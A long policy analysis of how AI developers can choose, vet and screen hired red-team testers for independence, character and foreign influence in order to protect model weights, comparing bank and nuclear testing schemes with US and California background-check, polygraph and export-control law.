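All the schemes have rules on independence, mainly to prevent biased results. A firm that designed a bank's defences has a reason not to find weaknesses in them. The European Commission bars testers from working for a provider that is defending the bank, or one of the technology suppliers involved, at the time of the test. A bank may use its own employees as testers if the authority approves and they have worked there for at least 12 months, but it must hire outsiders for at least every third test. The Bank of England requires an independent company for CBEST.

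Past work can also disqualify a firm. Under the European Central Bank's guidance, a conflict of interest exists if a firm's other services could unduly influence its judgement, and the bank and the firm must show that any earlier conflict has ended. The guidance also strongly recommends hiring a different firm for every test because a new firm may notice what earlier ones missed. This suits a bank better than an AI developer, because after four tests, four firms would have learned how to reach the model weights, and some of what the first firm learned could still be true. Alternating between two carefully vetted firms, or changing the testers within one, would bring in some fresh ideas at less risk.

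American nuclear plants had a dispute over the independence of the mock attackers who test their guards in force-on-force exercises. The attackers try to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, chose the security company Wackenhut to supply attackers for plants across the country. But Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of those plants, so it might lose guard contracts if its attackers won too often.

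Critics of the choice could point to a test at a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which the NRC did not regulate but where Wackenhut provided the guards. In January 2004, the US Energy Department's inspector general had reported that members of the guard force saw computer simulations of the planned attacks shortly before the test. In September 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that Wackenhut's relationship with the nuclear industry raised questions about the attackers' independence.

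The industry's choice had some merit. In earlier exercises, the attackers had often been guards with little training in terrorist tactics. A permanent team that practised together would probably attack better, and a company that already worked at nuclear plants knew what to look for.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let Wackenhut keep supplying the mock attackers but required it to keep them separate from the guards. Attackers could not take part in an exercise at the plant where they normally worked. The NRC evaluated the exercises itself, set standards for the attackers' performance and could require a different team if Wackenhut's did not meet them. Congress then passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which requires an exercise at each plant at least once every three years and directs the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

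This remedy stopped attackers from testing their immediate colleagues, but they still shared an employer with many of the guards, and that employer still gained when its guards did well. The EU's ban is simpler and gives better protection. An AI developer can adopt the same rule by barring any firm that monitors its network or sold it an alarm system from testing either one. The drawback is that the excluded firm may know the system best.

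Even complete independence is little evidence of loyalty, because a tester with no ties to the developer can judge its defences honestly and still sell the report to a foreign government. Neither the EU rules nor the CHECK standard requires a check on who owns the testing firm. In the European Central Bank's sample contract, the only clause about foreign countries protects the privacy of personal data that leaves the European Economic Area. The guidance does call for a firm's trading history and financial record, which might reveal that it badly needs money, but it does not cover where the firm's money comes from.

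### Who verifies the testers

Under European Commission rules, the testing firm is first vetted by the bank's control team, the small group of employees who manage the test and keep it secret from the defenders. Before signing a contract, the control team must send its evidence on the chosen firm to test managers at the financial authority. If the authority finds that the firm does not meet the requirements, including any from national security law, the bank may not hire it.

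Under CBEST, CREST accredits the firms, the bank's control group checks that the chosen firm is accredited, and the regulators oversee the test. Under CHECK, the firm's technical lead reviews each tester's application before passing it to the NCSC, and only testers registered with the NCSC may join a test. Each firm's contracts must also give the NCSC the right to obtain the finished reports. This lets the NCSC judge the quality of the work, though each report it collects is another copy to protect.

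| Scheme | Competence | Character | Ownership | Data handling | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA and its delegated regulation | Manager with 5 years' experience, two testers with 2 years each, 5 references | High reputability, but no specified background check | No ownership test; no simultaneous work on the bank's defences | Contract must cover storage, reporting and destruction | Bank's control team, with a veto for the authority |
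| TIBER-EU guidance | Same minimum experience, plus direct questioning of testers | Background check by the employer | No ownership test; no conflicting services | Need-to-know access, access logs, agreed destruction | Same as under DORA |
| CBEST | Accredited firm and certified managers | Relies on accreditation | Company independent of the bank | Secrecy and need-to-know sharing | CREST for accreditation, the bank's control group for the choice, the regulators for oversight |
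| CHECK | Professional title at Practitioner or Principal level | At least SC clearance | No ownership test in the standard | Cyber Essentials Plus; erasure or secure storage | NCSC for registration, government for vetting |
| Force-on-force exercises | NRC performance standards | Criminal-records and background checks | Common owner allowed if attackers and guards are separate | Federal rules on Safeguards Information | NRC for performance |

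The competence requirements in the table should reassure an AI developer less than they appear to. Character is harder to verify than competence, which a verifier can check by counting years of experience and telephoning a former client. Most schemes either leave the character check to the employer or fold it into a broader approval. CHECK is the exception because the government that sets the rule can also investigate the tester, a power that private developers lack.

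Choosing a firm can itself leak information. The European Central Bank notes that a testing firm's employees may know someone on the bank's defending team, because cybersecurity is a small field. It therefore recommends that the firm use a code name for the bank in its internal paperwork and quotation. An AI developer that takes bids from five firms also tells the four losing firms that a test is coming, and perhaps what it wants tested. The developer can leave the targets out of the tender and describe them only to the winner, after the checks.

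### When nobody can undo the theft

The bank schemes were built mainly to prevent accidents and biased results. The European Commission requires a bank to assess six kinds of risk before a test. One is the testers' access to sensitive information, but most of the others concern disruption, such as interrupted payment systems, corrupted data or incompletely restored systems. CREST likewise presents accredited firms and certified individuals as a way to reduce the risks of testing live systems. Bank regulators have good reason to concentrate on skill, because a skilled tester is less likely to crash a bank's systems.

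A bank can also repair much of the damage that a dishonest tester might do. It can reset stolen passwords, restore records from a backup and compensate customers. But if a tester helps a foreign state copy the weights of a frontier model, the developer cannot get the copy back or disable it. The developer may not notice the theft, because the original is still there.

The difference between banks and AI developers is clearest in insurance. The EU rules require testers to have full professional indemnity cover, including against misconduct and negligence. This is sensible protection for a bank whose payment system goes down for a day. An AI developer would need a very large policy just to recover the cost of training a stolen model, and the payment would not help people whom the thief later harmed with it. A developer should still require insurance, but should read the exclusions first, since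 insurers often refuse to pay for deliberate crimes or attacks by states.

No scheme described here was designed for a target that a thief could copy once and keep for good, although two of them protect against harm that nobody could fully repair. A government cannot recall a stolen secret, which may explain why CHECK requires clearances and the bank schemes do not. But CHECK firms test many kinds of government system, few of which hold a single file that would give a rival state so much at once. A successful attack on a nuclear plant could contaminate land for decades, but the mock attackers there rehearse sabotage, and a real saboteur would still have to get past the guards with weapons and explosives.

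As of December 2026, no comparable scheme for AI developers appears to exist. No public body accredits firms to attack AI developers' systems, registers individual testers or can veto a developer's choice of tester. The White House accord provides for auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI have set terms for embedded evaluators, but neither sets standards for hired red teams. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard comes closer to doing so, but it is voluntary.

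Until a similar scheme exists for AI red-teaming, a developer can hire firms accredited under existing ones. A firm with CBEST accreditation has at least convinced an outside body that it can run a dangerous test, and a CHECK firm employs people whom the British government has vetted. Neither credential makes a firm suitable for a simulated attack on model weights, and a developer outside the UK may get little help from British officials in finding out more.

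The developer can also recreate the veto by requiring a second approval from someone who does not answer to the executive commissioning the test, such as a member of the board's safety committee. That executive will want the test to start on time and will be tempted to overlook a missing reference or an unfinished background check. The second approver does not need to understand network security, only to read the evidence on each tester and block the test until that evidence is complete.

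## Background checks a company can run itself

The approver who can block a test needs evidence on each tester, and in most countries the developer and the red-team firm have to gather it themselves. They can follow the order of US government vetting, in which RAND counts up to six steps: a conditional job offer, a questionnaire, an initial screening, an investigation, an interview and a decision. But without a government's powers, they have no intelligence files to search, and former employers are free to ignore their letters.

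As a first step, the SL5 Task Force's draft standard (Thiergart and colleagues) would have people at every Sensitivity Level complete a "Private SF-86". This disclosure packet is modeled on the US government's SF-86 (Standard Form 86), which asks anyone seeking a sensitive post about their homes and jobs over the past decade, and about relatives, foreign contacts, debts and arrests. The private version relies on sources a private company may lawfully use, and it gives the checker a list of claims to test. A tester who lies on it will usually risk only losing the job, whereas lying on the real SF-86 is a federal crime.

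Suppose one of the network testers in the fictional team of twelve spent nine years breaking into foreign networks for the US National Security Agency (NSA) and joined the firm two years ago. Much of what the developer wants to know about those years is classified. The developer should tell her in writing to leave classified information off the form, because the developer has no right to hold it and she could go to prison for disclosing it. US intelligence agencies review former employees' CVs, so she can supply the version the NSA approved.

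### Checking the records

The checker first establishes the candidate's identity by meeting her, comparing her face with her passport, and comparing her details with official records. This stops crude impostors. Many of the North Korean IT workers who have taken remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities would have failed a meeting in person. The check does not stop a spy who uses her own name, or one whose government gave her a genuine passport in a false name. A former operator may also have worked under an alias that she still cannot disclose, and a search under her real name will miss that work.

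The checker verifies a tester's degrees and work history by phoning universities and past employers. He looks up the numbers himself, since an accomplice may answer the one on the CV. He can catch an invented degree or an unexplained gap, but many employers confirm only dates and job titles, so he seldom learns why someone left. The NSA is unlikely to tell him more than that. If a tester served under cover, her official employer may even confirm a job she never did.

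Criminal and civil court records show convictions, bankruptcies and lawsuits. A former employer's lawsuit over copied files would matter more to an AI developer than an old conviction for drunk driving. Searching these records misses unreported offences, and often those committed abroad. In California, screening agencies may not report convictions more than seven years old, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). The exception is for employers that a regulator explicitly requires to check, and AI developers are unlikely to qualify.

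A clean record is weak evidence of loyalty because few spies reach court. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) put US economic-espionage prosecutions at ten to twenty a year, compared with thousands of incidents. Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organisation, the 2430 Group, helps companies defend against such espionage, so he has some interest in a high estimate. Even if his estimate of incidents is ten times too high, most cases never reach court. Court records also omit what an agency dealt with privately, such as a reprimand for taking documents home.

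A credit report shows debts and late payments but not savings, so it would miss the more worrying case of a tester who has more money than her salary explains. California restricts employers' use of credit reports but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets, which should cover a tester. The employer's notice to her must identify the exception it relies on, according to *CA Notice of Background Investigation And Use of Credit Information*, a form from the screening company One Source. A classified career affects this check least, because banks report loans the same way whoever the borrower works for.

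Outside business deserves more attention than it usually gets. Company registers and professional profiles can reveal a second job, a consultancy or a stake in a company that sells software flaws, though they can miss a business registered in a relative's name. Lyons describes the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer convicted on fourteen counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking more than two thousand pages. Ding had openly pitched the stolen designs to investors in China as his own company's advantage, so someone looking into his outside business might have noticed.

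Former operators sometimes consult for their old agencies on work they cannot describe. The developer can still ask whether a tester does such work, how much time it takes, and whether it could require her to pass on what she learns from a client.

### Talking to people

At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the draft standard adds verified interviews with the tester and her referees to assess her character and reliability. Referees can describe things that databases don't record, such as whether she leaves laptops in taxis or has quarrelled with her employer over pay. But she chose them, so the checker should ask each one to name someone else who worked with her, and call that person too. Her former NSA colleagues will be less useful. One may say he would trust her with anything but be unable to give an example, and he may belong to a small circle of friends who all vouch for one another.

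In the subject interview, two people go through the form with the candidate and ask about anything that doesn't fit. People often mention in conversation what they left off a form, such as a debt or a hostile former partner. But some testers deceive strangers as part of their job, and intelligence services train operators to withstand questioning. The candidate's manner is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and the interviewers should concentrate on answers they can check.

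When a former government employee says she cannot discuss something, the company has no way to tell whether the law forbids it or she is avoiding the question. The company can still ask about her life since she left government, for instance whether anyone has offered her money for information or shown unusual interest in her clients.

### Decision, appeal and rechecks

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, suggests that developers adapt the US government's security clearance guidelines for their most sensitive roles. Under these guidelines, reviewers weigh factors such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability. They have room for judgement, so a debt that a tester disclosed and is repaying counts less against her than one she hid.

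The harder decision is how to treat the nine years that nobody can verify. If the developer treats them as clean, it relies on the NSA's old opinion of her, which the NSA may since have revised. If it rejects everyone with such a gap, its testers will never have worked for a state and will know less about how states attack. A reasonable compromise is to record the years as unknown, require everything since then to check out, and give her a role in which she can do little harm alone.

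An appeal protects a rejected candidate from mistakes, such as a conviction that belongs to someone with the same name or debts that a thief ran up in hers. Someone who took no part in the decision should hear the appeal within days, since a red-team test may last only three months. If the doubt concerns years she spent on classified work, she may have a good answer that she is not allowed to give. Appeals also carry a risk that most employers never face, because a spy who hears why he failed learns which part of his story to improve.

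Thiergart and colleagues set rescreening intervals of 18 months at SenL-1 and 13 months at SenL-5. These are surprisingly close, since a weight custodian could steal much more than a receptionist. The grades differ mostly in monitoring, which ranges from periodic criminal checks and account audits to intensive monitoring of how someone uses the most sensitive systems. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

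Rechecks can catch a new lawsuit or debt, but not a private conversation. They suit a firm that returns every year. For a single short test, the developer could repeat the quick record searches just before access begins. A tester's past classified work matters less at each recheck, because more of their recent history can be checked.

A signed agreement covers some of what checks miss. Under the draft standard, the terms are stricter for higher grades, and people sign again every year, after each rescreening, and whenever their grade or the agreement changes. The agreement lets the developer remove a tester for hiding a foreign contact without having to prove that she told the contact anything, though signing it will not deter a spy.

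Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that developers may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, an undated preview of what appears to be a revised text, describes a formal government partnership as the strongest assurance. It does not mention the Private SF-86, so the final standard may not include that form.

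### What US law allows

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, applies when a company obtains a report on someone from a business that compiles such reports. The employer must notify the person in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must also give them a copy of it and a summary of their rights, so that they can dispute errors.

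It is unclear whether these rules protect contractors, because the act refers to evaluating a person "as an employee". Several federal district courts have held that they do not. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Some Clarity* (2018) called one of these rulings, from Iowa, a common-sense reading of the statute. FTC staff disagree, and in an opinion letter they treated a trucking company's hiring of independent drivers as employment. *Are You Background Checking Your Contractors?*, an article by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, finds California courts more inclined to protect people who are not employees.

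A red-team tester is usually an employee of the firm, so if the firm moves her to other work because of the developer's report, it has arguably used the report to reassign an employee, which the act does cover. *Does the FCRA Apply to Background Checks for Independent Contractors?*, an article from the human-resources association SHRM, cites experts who recommend a hybrid approach to compliance because the law is unsettled. For a dozen testers, following the employee rules in full adds little more than some paperwork and a few days.

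Intelligence agencies use polygraphs despite doubts about their accuracy, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even requesting a lie-detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses. The act also covers anyone acting in an employer's interest, so it could bind a developer even when an outside firm employs the tester. That firm could not lawfully send the tester for a polygraph either.

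The act's exceptions offer a developer little help. An employer may request a test while investigating a specific loss, including one from industrial espionage, if the employee had access and the employer reasonably suspects her. The employer cannot use this exception to screen a team before a loss. Some guard and alarm companies may test applicants, but a red-team firm would struggle to qualify as one. Federal agencies may test contractors on certain national-security work, but a developer cannot use that exception itself.

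### The dispute over California's disclosure duties

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) matters because most frontier AI developers are headquartered there. It covers reports on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. *Civil Code section 1786.16* requires an employer that wants such a report from an outside agency to name the agency in a separate document, describe the nature and scope of the investigation, and get the person's written permission. If the person ticks a box to request a copy, the employer must send one within three business days of receiving the report.

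An employer that violates the act can owe at least $10,000 plus lawyers' fees to a person who sues individually and wins, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act Basics* (2019), a guide from a privacy group. Justice Chin (2018), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Connor v. First Student, Inc*, rejected the argument that the act is too vague for employers to follow.

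Lyons told the Senate committee that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from running counterintelligence checks, because nobody should have to give such an assessment to the person it assesses. Suppose outside investigators report to a developer on Monday that a tester meets a foreign diplomat every month. The tester can have a copy of the report by Thursday. If he is a spy, he learns what the developer knows and can warn the diplomat before anyone questions him.

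The act is less restrictive than Lyons suggests. It does not forbid questions about foreign ties, and the duties to give notice and a copy do not apply when the employer is investigating suspected wrongdoing by the person being checked. The *California Code, Civil Code* lets people inspect an agency's file on them, but the agency need not reveal sources that it used only for the report, except in a lawsuit.

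A developer can also run background checks with its own staff. California's *Civil Code section 1786.53* then requires it to give the tester copies of public records such as arrests and court judgments, normally within seven days. The tester can waive that right, but must still receive the copies if the developer rejects her because of them. The section does not require the developer to share its own analysis of the records. In-house staff must still follow the state's rules on criminal history, according to *Obtaining a Background Check and Investigation by Employers*, a guide from the business group CalChamber.

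A large developer with its own counterintelligence team can therefore keep its assessment confidential, but a small one that has to hire investigators often cannot, and Lyons has a point about such companies. The exception for suspected wrongdoing doesn't cover routine checks, because they start without a suspicion.

Lyons wants Congress to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign influence. Just Security proposes a narrower override that would lift only the relevant procedural requirements, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. It also suggests using a June 2026 presidential memorandum under which agencies may help AI companies vet personnel. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the developer only a recommendation about access.

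Privacy advocates have good reasons to defend the duties. California's *Civil Code section 1786* states that identity theft can go undetected for years, and that people are best protected if they receive copies of reports about them. A tester whose file contains a stranger's conviction can correct it only if she knows it is there. In a small field, several developers might use the same screening agency, and she could lose work with all of them over one uncorrected mistake. A secret government recommendation would leave her even less able to defend herself.

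A fair override would probably let employers withhold the counterintelligence part of a report for a limited time, while keeping the rules on consent and the right to correct ordinary records. A broader override needs better evidence, since Lyons gave the committee no example of a company that had lost secrets because of ICRAA.

### When another firm employs the tester

The developer and the red-team firm still have to agree who will do the checking. The simplest arrangement is for the firm to certify in writing that everyone has passed, but then the developer learns nothing about the quality of the checks. Auditing the firm's files is better because an auditor can see whether someone telephoned the referees, but the audit can't supply information the firm never asked for. If the developer vets each person itself, it gets its own evidence, but this takes weeks and requires people to hand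 over private papers to a company they don't work for.

The tester's grade is a good basis for choosing. For the fictional team, the work could be divided like this:

| Grade | Testers | What the firm does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-2 | 2 researchers | Checks records and certifies the result | Confirms identity and audits one of the two files |
| SenL-3 | 2 entry testers and the tool builder | Checks records and telephones referees | Reads all three files and repeats any weak check |
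| SenL-4 and SenL-5 | The other 7 | Hands over its files | Carries out every step itself, including interviews |

The firm sees its testers every day, so it should also watch for changes in their behaviour and tell the developer at once if it disciplines or dismisses one. The developer should decide only whether a tester gets access, and leave the firm to decide whether to keep employing her. This makes a court less likely to treat the developer as her second employer.

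Sharing vetting files can cause legal trouble in California. Under ICRAA's definitions, as reproduced by FindLaw, anyone who collects information about people for a fee to supply reports to others is an agency. A firm that charges for its testers' vetting files might fit that description. The act also restricts who may order a report, mainly to those with purposes such as employment, insurance or renting out a home. A developer that denied any employment purpose to avoid the notice rules might therefore have no right to the report. It is safer to get the tester's written consent and offer her a copy.

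The contract should list everyone who will work on the test, and nobody else should get access. US government guidance quoted by Thiergart and colleagues recommends such a list for outside companies that build systems, so the customer can confirm that each person has passed the checks.

The list of vetted testers will change during the contract. If a network tester is injured in week six and vetting a replacement takes four weeks, the tester's pair loses about a third of the test. The developer can avoid this delay by vetting one or two reserves at the start. The draft standard also permits provisional access during vetting if other controls compensate, so a replacement could begin under close supervision on systems far from the model weights. The developer should be able to cancel the contract if the firm regularly replaces vetted people soon after signing, because such a firm is either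 badly run or avoiding the checks.

Subcontractors are harder to keep track of. A red-team firm might pay a freelancer to copy a login page or rent servers from a company the developer has never heard of. Thiergart and colleagues want the developer's security requirements to apply throughout the supply chain, with checks on fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. For a short test, it is simpler to ban subcontracting unless the developer has approved each person by name. Screening agencies also use subcontractors, and a freelance researcher at a courthouse may learn the names of both the tester and the client.

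### Vetting files as a target

In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handled background investigations for much of the federal government, disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. They used a login stolen from a contractor that carried out investigations for OPM. US officials suspected China.

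An intelligence service could use such records to choose whom to recruit, because they show who has debts, who has relatives abroad and what applicants would rather keep private. A developer's files cover far fewer people, but each file may be more valuable. If the files include grades, a thief can see, for example, which three of twelve testers know the full route to the weights and which of them needs money.

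A foreign intelligence service may already have some testers' background-investigation records. In 2015, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) said that anyone it had investigated since 2000 was highly likely to be affected by a breach of those records. If OPM investigated a tester during that period, a foreign service may know more about the tester's relatives and old debts than the developer can find out.

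To limit the damage from a theft, the developer can destroy the bank statements and interview notes after the decision and keep the result, the consent forms and a short note of the reasons. Its lawyers may object because, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a tester can sue under ICRAA for up to two years after identifying a violation. One compromise is to keep the full file only if the tester has disputed the result, and to store it encrypted and offline, away from the test plan. The firm and the screening agency will also have copies, so their contracts should set a date for deleting them.

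## Screening testers and their firms for foreign influence

Court records and bank statements rarely show whether a foreign government has leverage over a tester, though they can show that she is honest and solvent. A tester with a clean record may have a brother who runs a shop abroad that the local police could close at any time. Her employer may owe money to a fund that a foreign government controls. Many testers and firms have some tie to another country, so the hard part is deciding which ties a foreign government could exploit.

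### What a foreign government could use against a tester

Just Security suggests adapting the US clearance guidelines for sensitive roles. These guidelines come from Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which contains thirteen, lettered A to M, according to a Federal Register notice. Guidelines A to C deal with loyalty and foreign ties.

Guideline A, on allegiance to the United States, covers people who have taken part in espionage, sabotage or attempts to overthrow the government, or who sympathise with those who do. A private screener will rarely find evidence of this kind. Guideline C, on foreign preference, covers conduct that puts another country's interests ahead of American ones, such as hiding a foreign passport or taking a post in a foreign army. A second citizenship does not disqualify anyone by itself.

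Guideline B, on foreign influence, is the most useful for a developer because it does not depend on disloyalty. *Understanding Guideline B*, an article on a job site for people with clearances, quotes the central concern that foreign contacts and interests matter if they divide a person's allegiance or if someone could use them to manipulate the person. Even a loyal tester may be vulnerable to coercion if a foreign police force is holding her mother.

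Decisions under Guideline B, which covers foreign influence, depend on the details of each case. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*, Foreman (2026), an administrative judge who hears clearance disputes, found nothing disqualifying under Guideline C but concluded that the applicant had not overcome the concerns about foreign influence. In an earlier case, the Department of Defense (2017) raised concerns about an applicant's ties to Afghanistan, but the judge granted access to sensitive information.

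Family is usually the most serious concern, because a government can threaten any relative within its reach. The screener finds out which of the tester's relatives live abroad, who employs them and how often the tester speaks to them. The local police have more power over a tester through a mother she phones every night than through a cousin she meets at weddings. The country matters too, because some states jail the relatives of people who defy them, though most do not.

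A tester's friends and professional contacts matter mainly because recruiters pose as them. The screener wants to know who made the first approach and whether the contact keeps bringing up her work. Foreign travel lets a recruiter meet her out of sight of her own government and gives border officers a chance to copy her laptop. Four weekends in a city where she knows nobody need a better explanation than a yearly trip to see grandparents.

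A foreign government can use money to reward a tester or to threaten her. A monthly consulting fee from abroad may be payment for something else, and the government could seize a flat she owns there. If she has worked for a foreign government, former colleagues can ask her for favours, and she may have promised that government secrecy. Such work also shows that she has sold her skills to a state before, so the developer should find out which state and what she did for it.

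US arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), contain a shorter test. eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* (2026) sets out when a foreign company that lawfully receives American defence goods or data may share them with employees of other nationalities. One way to qualify is to have employees sign a confidentiality agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. These include:

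- regular travel to such a country, or a home there;
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals;
- business relationships with people from it;
- a salary or other continuing payment from it;
- continued allegiance to it, or other acts that suggest the employee might pass goods or data on.

Nationality alone does not bar anyone. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, which include China, the company must presume a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

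This rule does not govern a US developer screening testers in California, and a developer that borrows its test should not apply it literally. People who work near AI research have continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Just Security cites a survey in which 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China. Applied literally, the test would exclude a tester who regularly socializes with one of them. DDTC, the State Department office that administers the rule, describes "substantive contact" as a discretionary standard. A developer should use the same discretion, asking how close a contact is and what the other person could demand of the tester.

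The list of restricted countries also changes. In September 2026 the State Department removed its entry for Ethiopia and revised the one for Somalia, according to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026). Anyone using a questionnaire with last year's list will ask some testers the wrong questions.

### False consultancies and real ones

Former intelligence staff attract foreign recruiters because they know secrets and often need work. In April 2025, after the US government began dismissing employees in large numbers, its National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, were posing as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks to approach current and former officials online.

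Max Lesser, an analyst at the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, traced a network of apparent consultancies that advertised for dismissed federal workers. He described it as part of a wider group of fake firms that also sought out AI researchers. The companies shared websites and servers and had links to a Chinese technology company, but nobody publicly proved that the Chinese government ran them. In November 2025, the British security service MI5 told members of Parliament that two recruiters' LinkedIn profiles were fronts for Chinese intelligence.

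The recruiter usually starts by paying for a short report on a harmless, public subject. He praises it, then orders another on something slightly less public. By the time he asks for a secret, the writer has taken his money several times and may have hidden the payments from her employer. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who had fallen behind on his mortgage, answered a LinkedIn message in 2017 and was soon dealing with a man who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank. Mallory sold him classified documents and received a 20-year prison sentence in 2019.

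A foreign recruiter might offer a tester $2,000 for a ten-page report on how Western companies test their AI security, though honest clients commission such reports too. The developer can ask each tester to list every offer of paid consulting from the past two years, including any they turned down, and check whether the clients exist. It should treat a tester who reports a strange offer as more reliable, because testers will stop reporting offers if they lose work for it.

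Some foreign employers are open about who they are. In 2021, three former members of the US intelligence agencies or armed forces agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to settle charges over hacking services they provided to the United Arab Emirates. Congress tightened the law on such work the following year. The current text, section 3073a of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, applies to people who held a "covered intelligence position". This is a post that the head of an agency has designated because it has access to sensitive sources, methods or similar matters. Contractors and military personnel assigned to an intelligence agency can hold such posts.

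After leaving a covered post, a person may never do security, intelligence or military work for the governments of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. For any other foreign government, the ban lasts 30 months. Both bans also cover indirect work and work for companies that a foreign government controls or largely finances. An agency head can waive a ban for up to five years at a time if this will not harm national security. Former staff must report permitted work of this kind when they accept it and at least once a year afterwards. Anyone who knowingly breaks the rules risks up to five years in prison. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712* describes guidance under the law that recognises some foreign work as good for US interests.

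This law matters to an AI developer because an American red-team firm may also work for foreign governments. If the firm tests a foreign ministry's network, a tester who left a covered post last year may commit a crime by helping, and an intelligence service that knew about it could blackmail her. A tester who is unsure whether a proposed job falls under the law can ask her old agency for a written opinion. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Government Employment by Armed Services Retirees* explains the separate limits on foreign government work by retired members of the regular armed forces. Many of these retirees have an intelligence background, since about 80 percent of the intelligence workforce is in Defense Department agencies.

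But a tester can comply with section 3073a and still have worrying ties. The lifetime ban applies only to people who held a covered post after agencies issued new rules under a December 2022 amendment. It doesn't apply to a hacker who left the NSA in 2019, and many posts were never covered. The Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees* says staff of its intelligence office will be told whether their post is covered, so the developer can at least ask a former official what her agency told her. The developer should then ask about all her work for foreign governments, whether or not she had to report it.

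### Deemed exports and the letter of June 2026

Export law can keep a tester away from a system even if the developer trusts her. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country of nationality. A developer that lets a French tester on a work visa read controlled source code in San Francisco may therefore need a licence to export it to France. The rule does not treat permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons.

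Companies in other industries manage this with a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets who may access which controlled material. Just Security recommends that AI developers adopt such plans and log what employees ask internal models, because a model can generate controlled information on demand. These plans are hard to apply to red-team tests because a tester who has just captured an engineer's account cannot know what is in it, whereas an employee's job determines which files she will open.

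Source code and the results of weapons-related evaluations may be export-controlled, but most of what testers see, such as passwords and network plans, probably is not. Each licence application covers one foreign person, and the developer has to keep that tester away from controlled work until officials decide, which could take up most of a three-month test. It is easier to put the dummy target on a network with no controlled material, or to assign the part of the attack that involves such material to testers who need no licence.

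The law can also change during a test. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, or to give any foreign person access to them. This was an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company for a particular item, and it took effect without the public notice that precedes most rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls on AI models unprecedented and noted that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

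Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters (2026). The order applied to foreign nationals much more broadly, even to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access.

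On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the requirement. His letter explicitly covered deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The withdrawal applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the department could send another letter about a future model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

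If a developer had received such a letter halfway through a red-team test, when two foreign testers were close to accessing the model weights, it would have had to remove them that day. A developer should therefore know before the test which testers are foreign persons under export law, have a vetted replacement for each one who could get that close, and settle in the contract who pays for the lost time.

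### Whether to hire only citizens

After an episode like that, a developer might prefer to accept only American citizens. Checking a passport takes minutes, whereas judging someone's ties to her uncle takes days and may produce the wrong answer. A team of citizens could also have kept working under the June letter.

The risk of coercion is a better argument for screening testers' foreign ties. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese tester in California may have parents whose pensions, jobs and freedom depend on officials in China, and she may need the consulate to renew her passport. She might be honest and still give in to pressure, and no interview can establish whether she would.

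But citizenship is a poor measure of this danger. If she becomes an American citizen, her parents will still live in the same flat. Mallory was a US citizen, so a citizens-only rule would have let him through. US intelligence agencies generally employ only citizens, so nearly every former American operator would also pass, and the rule would not help the developer distinguish among the people it most needs to tell apart.

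A citizens-only rule also excludes talented people. A study cited by Just Security found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. This is a strong objection to applying the rule to a research laboratory, but a weaker one for a red team of twelve. A developer could probably fill such a team with Americans, though the team would lose former British or Israeli operators who know different methods.

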